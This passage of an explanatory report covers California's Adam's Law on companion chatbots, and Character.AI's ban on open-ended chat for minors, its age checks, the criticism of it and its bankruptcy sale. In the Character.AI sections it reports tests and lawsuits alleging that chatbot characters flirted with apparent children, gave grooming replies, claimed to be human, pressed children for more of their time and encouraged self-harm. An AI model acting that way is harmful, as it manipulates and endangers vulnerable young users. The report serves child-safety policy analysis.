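Other child safety groups objected to both the ballot measure's content and the process. On March 18, 2026, critics published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". The advocacy group Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement. These criticisms appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law. The committee reported that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had halted the ballot effort, and that both supporters and opponents of the bill preferred to settle the issue through ordinary legislation.

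Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute also takes money from companies whose products it evaluates, which is a good reason to read its ratings critically. Despite this funding and the ballot deal, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT Unacceptable for minors later in 2026.

### What Adam's Law requires

On March 26, eight days after the open letter, Steyer endorsed the new legislation by Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), he said that it "sets a baseline of responsibility". This time the organization was just one of the bill's supporters, and the bill had no outside sponsor. Common Sense Media still had considerable influence, as the committee's analysts wrote that the bill built on the framework in the ballot measure.

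The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0, and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4. In *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, Adam's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward". The release also says that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT", an allegation OpenAI disputes. Newsom signed the law on September 10, 2026.

Adam's Law covers companion chatbots and keeps SB 243's definition of them, which depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs. Two lawyers, Eichen and Leong, write in *Adam's Law* (2026), their summary of the act, that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Companies that don't allow users under 18, such as Anthropic, have few duties beyond checking ages and publishing how they do it.

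**Age.** A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, the age will usually come from a signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store. If there is no signal, as often happens in a web browser, the company must follow the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The draft rules for that law allow face scans and identity documents but not a user's own statement of age.

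According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), chatbots must by default keep no memory between conversations with child users and send them no push notifications. They must also by default limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Parents must also be able to block access for children under 16.

The crisis protocol requires companies to refer children to crisis services. If a company concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked, let the child connect directly to a crisis line, or do both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the law's text allows them to choose the crisis line instead.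 If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

Companies must take "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or conscious, encouraging reliance on them for emotional support, or discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult. Garcia and the Raines allege several of these behaviors.

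**Audits.** Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and must submit to independent audits. Earlier drafts required every audit report to go to the attorney general. In the final version, the attorney general can only request a report "for cause", according to official summaries collected by CalMatters (2026). A general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk was also dropped late in the process.

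The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties begin on July 1. As written, it deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors without waiting until July, so there may be six months when neither set of rules applies.

### OpenAI's support and the objections

OpenAI supported the law after helping to negotiate it. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a reversal, since the company had wanted to stop state AI laws a year earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the talks. OpenAI's vice president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, praised the bill in a letter to Newsom but also mentioned later opportunities to "improve key provisions", so the company may try to change it. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that a late amendment narrowed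 the situations in which families can sue. It is unclear whether OpenAI had any part in that amendment.

Other companies' lobbyists were less happy. TechNet, a trade group, complained in the summer that SB 243 was too new for anyone to know whether it worked. Shekhovtsova (2026) makes the same objection to the state's new child safety laws generally in *California is reshaping online access in the name of child safety*. That's reasonable, since SB 243 had been in force for only eight months when Newsom signed its replacement. But the legislature would have needed years to collect good evidence, while children went on using the products. TechNet's objection to the time limits is harder to answer. A 17-year-old writing an essay with a general-purpose chatbot gets the same two hours as one role-playing a romance, and cannot extend them without a parent's linked account.

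Some child safety groups thought the bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and Parent Collective wanted it to follow a New York bill that borrowed from AB 1064. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a clear ban on simulating friendship or affection with children. The final text bans romance and claims of a special relationship, but a chatbot can still act as a child's friend.

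### How much of its position became law?

| | Common Sense Media's advice | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Companion apps | Chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship, including some general-purpose ones | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs, probably including some general-purpose ones |
| Access for minors | None | Only if the chatbot is not foreseeably capable of the listed harms | Allowed, with protections |
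| What companies must do | Keep minors out until products are safe | Rule out foreseeable harmful behavior | Assess risks and take reasonable measures |
| Romance | Avoided by keeping minors out | Bars erotic or sexually explicit interactions | Also covers expressions of romantic interest |
| Age checks | Needed to keep minors out | Required from 2027; until then, only known minors covered | Determine age or protect everyone |
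| Time limits | Not relevant | None | One hour per session and two hours a day by default |

Common Sense Media did not win its main demand, which was to keep minors off dangerous chatbots no matter how hard the makers had tried to fix them. AB 1064 would have done that. Adam's Law instead lets a company keep its teenage users if it takes reasonable precautions, even if its chatbot sometimes fails. The organization had already moved toward that approach in its deal with OpenAI.

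In other respects Adam's Law goes further than the bill Newsom vetoed. It restricts nonsexual romance, limits how long children can chat and requires independent audits, which the organization had wanted since early 2025. It also does more to address the problems alleged in the Raine case than the original advice on companion apps could have, because that advice didn't apply to ChatGPT.

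## Why did Character.AI end open-ended chat for minors, and how was it received?

Sixteen days after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats starting November 25, 2025. These are free back-and-forth conversations with its AI characters. The company said regulators and others had raised questions about how these chats affect teenagers. It also faced lawsuits and possible new laws. Child safety advocates mostly welcomed the decision but doubted that the company could tell which users were minors. The company filed for bankruptcy a year later, and a new owner may not keep the policy.

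### What the company changed

Character.AI had admitted users as young as 13 in the United States. Deccan Herald reports that minors got a more limited version, which ran on a different AI model. In December 2024, after the first lawsuits, the company announced limits on what teenagers could write and what characters could reply. From March 2025, teenagers could add a parent's email address, and the parent would then get a weekly report on their time in the app and their top characters. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, a study by the parents' advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, points out that this option was not part of setting up an account, so teenagers had to find it themselves. As of August 2025, the company did not verify users' ages.

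*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks until chat ended altogether.

To enforce the ban, the company introduced age assurance, meaning methods of finding out whether a user is a minor. According to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of a report by The Verge, the company built a model that estimates age from the kinds of characters a user chooses and other data from the site and third parties. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, the company moves the account to the restricted version. Adults moved by mistake can prove their age through Persona, an outside service. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that the checks can extend to selfies and government identity documents.

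Minors could still use the rest of the app. The company promised to let them make videos, stories and streams with the characters, and it launched "Stories", a choose-your-own-adventure format with AI-generated images and voices. It also said it would set up and fund the AI Safety Lab, which K-12 Dive describes as an independent nonprofit working on safety for AI entertainment. It is unclear what became of the lab.

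Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users (at most about 2 million people) had reported being under 18, according to aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, a copy of a news report. The true number of minors was probably higher, since a child could get an adult account by entering a false birthdate.

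### Why it acted

In its announcement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited news reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It referred to questions about the content teenagers might encounter and how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". Common Sense Media had made an argument close to this last point in April. Teenagers could still become attached to a character even if a better filter stopped sexual replies.

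Anand denied in an interview that specific safety concerns had prompted the decision, and cited open questions about the long-term effects of chatbots. His account is hard to accept in full, because the company mentioned regulators' questions about content in its announcement.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children, covering seven companies including Character.AI and OpenAI. On October 28, the day before Character.AI's announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The bill's announcement probably affected the timing at most, since Character.AI could hardly have designed an age model and a four-week phase-out in a day.

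The lawsuits also gave the company a financial reason to act. Besides Garcia, two Texas families were suing over alleged harm to children aged 11 and 17. In May, Judge Conway had let Garcia pursue product liability claims over defects such as missing age checks. Any minor who kept chatting could become a plaintiff, so ending their chats could limit new claims, although it would not resolve the existing ones.

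Character.AI had also received embarrassing publicity. Earlier that October, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that users had chatted with more than 3,000 times. It kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. In September, the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had published results from much longer tests. Adult researchers created accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15 and spent about 50 hours talking with 50 characters. They counted 669 harmful replies, or roughly one every five minutes. They classed 296 of these as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation, such as claiming to be human or demanding more of the child's time.

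The total exaggerates the number of separate failures, because a single role-play could contribute many replies. After a 15-minute trial, the researchers dropped the 24 characters that gave the least engaging conversation, and they sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, so ordinary teenagers might not have met harmful replies at the same rate. But every character had at least 5,000 previous interactions, so the researchers were not picking obscure ones, and they told each character the child's age within the first five minutes. Together with Common Sense Media's tests in April, the results are good evidence that the company's earlier protections for teenagers did not work.

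Regulatory scrutiny is the best-supported reason for the decision, because Character.AI cited it. The lawsuits very likely mattered too. The company also had fairly little to lose, if minors really made up less than a tenth of its users.

The evidence tying the decision to Common Sense Media is weak. Character.AI did not name the "safety experts" it had listened to. It had also left chat open to teenagers for six months after Common Sense Media advised against it, and the FTC inquiry and the GUARD Act both came later in that period. The organization may have had an indirect influence. ParentsTogether Action cited its risk assessment, and so did Kentucky's attorney general in a later lawsuit against the company. But Common Sense Media had not been asking for a voluntary restriction. Six weeks before the announcement, Torney had told senators that "minor tweaks or voluntary industry commitments"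 would not solve the problem.

### Praise, with conditions

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing the company, gave the warmest response. In *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), he said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company "take responsibility in this manner", but that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done. However, Character.AI admitted no liability when it agreed to settle Garcia's case about ten weeks later.

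Other advocates gave more qualified praise. In the National Parents Union's *NPU Statement on Character.AI’s Move to Bar Children Under 18* (2025), its president, Keri Rodrigues, called the decision "a good start" but also "the bare minimum", and said that voluntary action by tech companies was a Band-Aid. Josh Golin, head of the advocacy group Fairplay, found the decision promising but wanted a law applying the same rule to every AI company. In Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025), he argued that companies such as Instagram had made similar announcements under pressure and usually failed to keep their promises.

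Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, instead saw the decision as successful self-regulation, comparable to age ratings for films and video games, and expected more companies to adopt age checks. The weakness of this comparison is that a company can drop its own rule whenever it likes, as the bankruptcy later showed.

Bergman hoped that other companies would do the same. Character.AI called its steps more conservative than those of its peers, but Nomi and Replika already excluded teenagers, so the ban only brought Character.AI into line with them. The comparison is fairer for companies with general-purpose chatbots, and the big ones did not adopt a similar ban. Nolan reports that Meta chose parental controls that would let parents shut off a child's chats with AI characters. OpenAI later built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

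### Objections to the ban

Megan Garcia said that the company's plan to verify ages was "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved". Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, called the decision a good first step but said that the company should have had age limits from the start. She also objected that it left the chatbots' design unchanged for adults, some of whom are vulnerable to the same manipulation. If the human-like design causes dependence, it can still do so after a user turns 18, though the company could fairly reply that a rule for minors is still worth having.

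Jain also said that the company had not considered how suddenly losing access to the chats might affect young people who had become emotionally dependent on them. The phase-out partly addressed this, but it lasted less than four weeks and was the same for everyone, however attached they were. Anand said that a backlash from users would not change the decision. If some teenagers depended on the characters so much that losing them was dangerous, that is a reason both to doubt that the chats were safe and to end them more carefully. There is little evidence about what these teenagers did next. Some may have moved to other apps with weaker protections, and some may have spent the time on something else.

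The better age checks that critics called for reduce privacy, because they require the company to learn more about its users. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* notes that Character.AI's privacy terms allowed it to share data with advertising partners, and warns that smaller AI firms might be tempted to make money from the data that age checks produce. Character.AI limits the problem somewhat by not requiring most adults to show an identity document. Instead, a model estimates their age from their behavior, including which characters they talk to, which can be very revealing on this app. Adults whom the model mistakes for teenagers have to provide more data or lose open-ended chat.

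Character.AI argued in the Garcia case that users had a right to receive its chatbot's output, and later cut minors off from much of that output. The two positions don't conflict legally, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and Farley argued that it protects a company's choice of whom to talk to. Teenagers who used the characters for creative writing still lost something that Stories only partly replaces. The free speech objection is much stronger against a law such as the GUARD Act, which would take the choice away from companies and parents.

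### Did the ban keep minors out?

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the restriction as in force from November 25, 2025. However, ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* reports that the company checked ages on existing children's accounts but not on new adult ones, so a child could open a new account with a false age and keep chatting.

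Kentucky made much the same allegation when it sued the company and its founders on January 8, 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the restriction applies only to users who report being under 18, and that children can still easily reach open-ended chat by "entering in a fake birthdate" or using other workarounds.

The company had said it would run both new and existing users through its age model. Both accounts could be true, because the model relies partly on which characters a person talks to and may have little data when an account is new. A child who lied about their age could then chat freely until the model had enough data. The company does not appear to have published how long this takes or how many minors the model misses. Outsiders could find out by opening accounts with adult birthdates, behaving like 14-year-olds and recording when the app restricts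 them. Neither Kentucky's allegation nor the ParentsTogether article gives such results.

Kentucky and ParentsTogether also object to Stories. The state alleges that minors can use it to set up scenes of explicit relationships and violence between AI characters, and ParentsTogether found cartoon characters acting out disturbing scenarios. These criticisms suggest that the ban did more to address teenagers' attachment to characters than their exposure to unsuitable content, because a teenager directing a story isn't in a relationship with a character but can still see such content.

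On October 7, 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed an unredacted version of the complaint, much of which had originally been blacked out. Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that the new version quotes conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children, but it did not give everyone's age, and it is unclear how the chats came about. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz, but has previously said that it prioritizes users' safety. Google, which is not a defendant in this case, said it had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

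We can learn little about the ban from the quoted conversations, since it took effect only in the last weeks of 2025. They are more relevant to Jain's point about adults, who can still use open-ended chat. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that an Android Authority reporter tried to reproduce the behavior and couldn't. Safety measures that the company added later may explain this, but one reporter's attempts are not enough to show that the problem is gone.

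### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. The company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The ban may have contributed by driving away some users, but teenagers were a small share of the declared total, and the company also faced lawsuits and state investigations.

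Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court about the company's safety and privacy practices. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says the states are concerned that the limits on minors' access are "not compulsory" and incomplete, and that a future purchaser could circumvent or reverse them. The last concern seems the most serious, because a buyer of a company that loses money every month has a reason to want more users, and even Adam's Law would not force the buyer to keep the ban.

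A second dispute was about users' data. On November 14 the company chose an opening bid of $10 million for the app from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm incorporated the day before, and tried to keep the firm's backers secret. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge made the company name the backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors. By then 42 attorneys general were opposing the terms of the sale, saying the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The bid put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, as saying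 that children had trusted the chatbots with "their innermost thoughts and deepest fears".

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney won a separate $20 million license to some of the company's technology, excluding the app and users' chats. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative.

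Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, that it will not transfer any under-18 accounts or their data to the buyer. This is a substantial concession to the states, but it depends on the same age checks as the ban. If a 15-year-old signed up as an adult and the model did not detect this, the account and its chats would presumably go to the new owner. The company also says that the buyer is committed to its "high safety and privacy standards", but the announcement does not mention the ban on open-ended chat for minors.

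As of December 5, 2026, the judge had not approved the sale. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close the sale around December 31.
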